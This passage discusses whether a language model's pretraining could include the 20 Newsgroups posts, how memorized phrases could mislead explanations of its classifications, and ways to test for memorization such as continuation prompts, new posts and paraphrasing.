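The posts have been online since the 1990s, so a language model's pretraining data could include them. That would affect explanations as well as accuracy. Files from the original version contain a header line that names the newsgroup, so pretraining on them would pair each post with its label. The model might then identify the newsgroup of a stripped post from an odd phrase it had memorized. An explanation that highlighted the phrase would be faithful, but a reader would mistake the phrase for evidence about the topic.

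The 20 Newsgroups posts are public, so a language model may have been trained on them, but this does not show that any particular model was. The best evidence would be the model's training data, if its developer has published them. Otherwise, researchers could give the model the first half of a post and see whether it continues word for word. Long exact continuations would be strong evidence that the model was trained on the post, unless the text is a famous quotation or a standard FAQ. Their absence would prove little, because models do not memorize all their training data.

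Comparing the classifier's accuracy on the old posts with its accuracy on newly written posts about the same 20 subjects would also help test for memorization. Lower accuracy on the new posts would not prove memorization, since people no longer write as they did on Usenet in 1993. Paraphrasing the old posts would keep their subjects and arguments but remove the exact wording. If the model's predictions and most relevant features stayed the same, they probably would not depend on recall of that wording.
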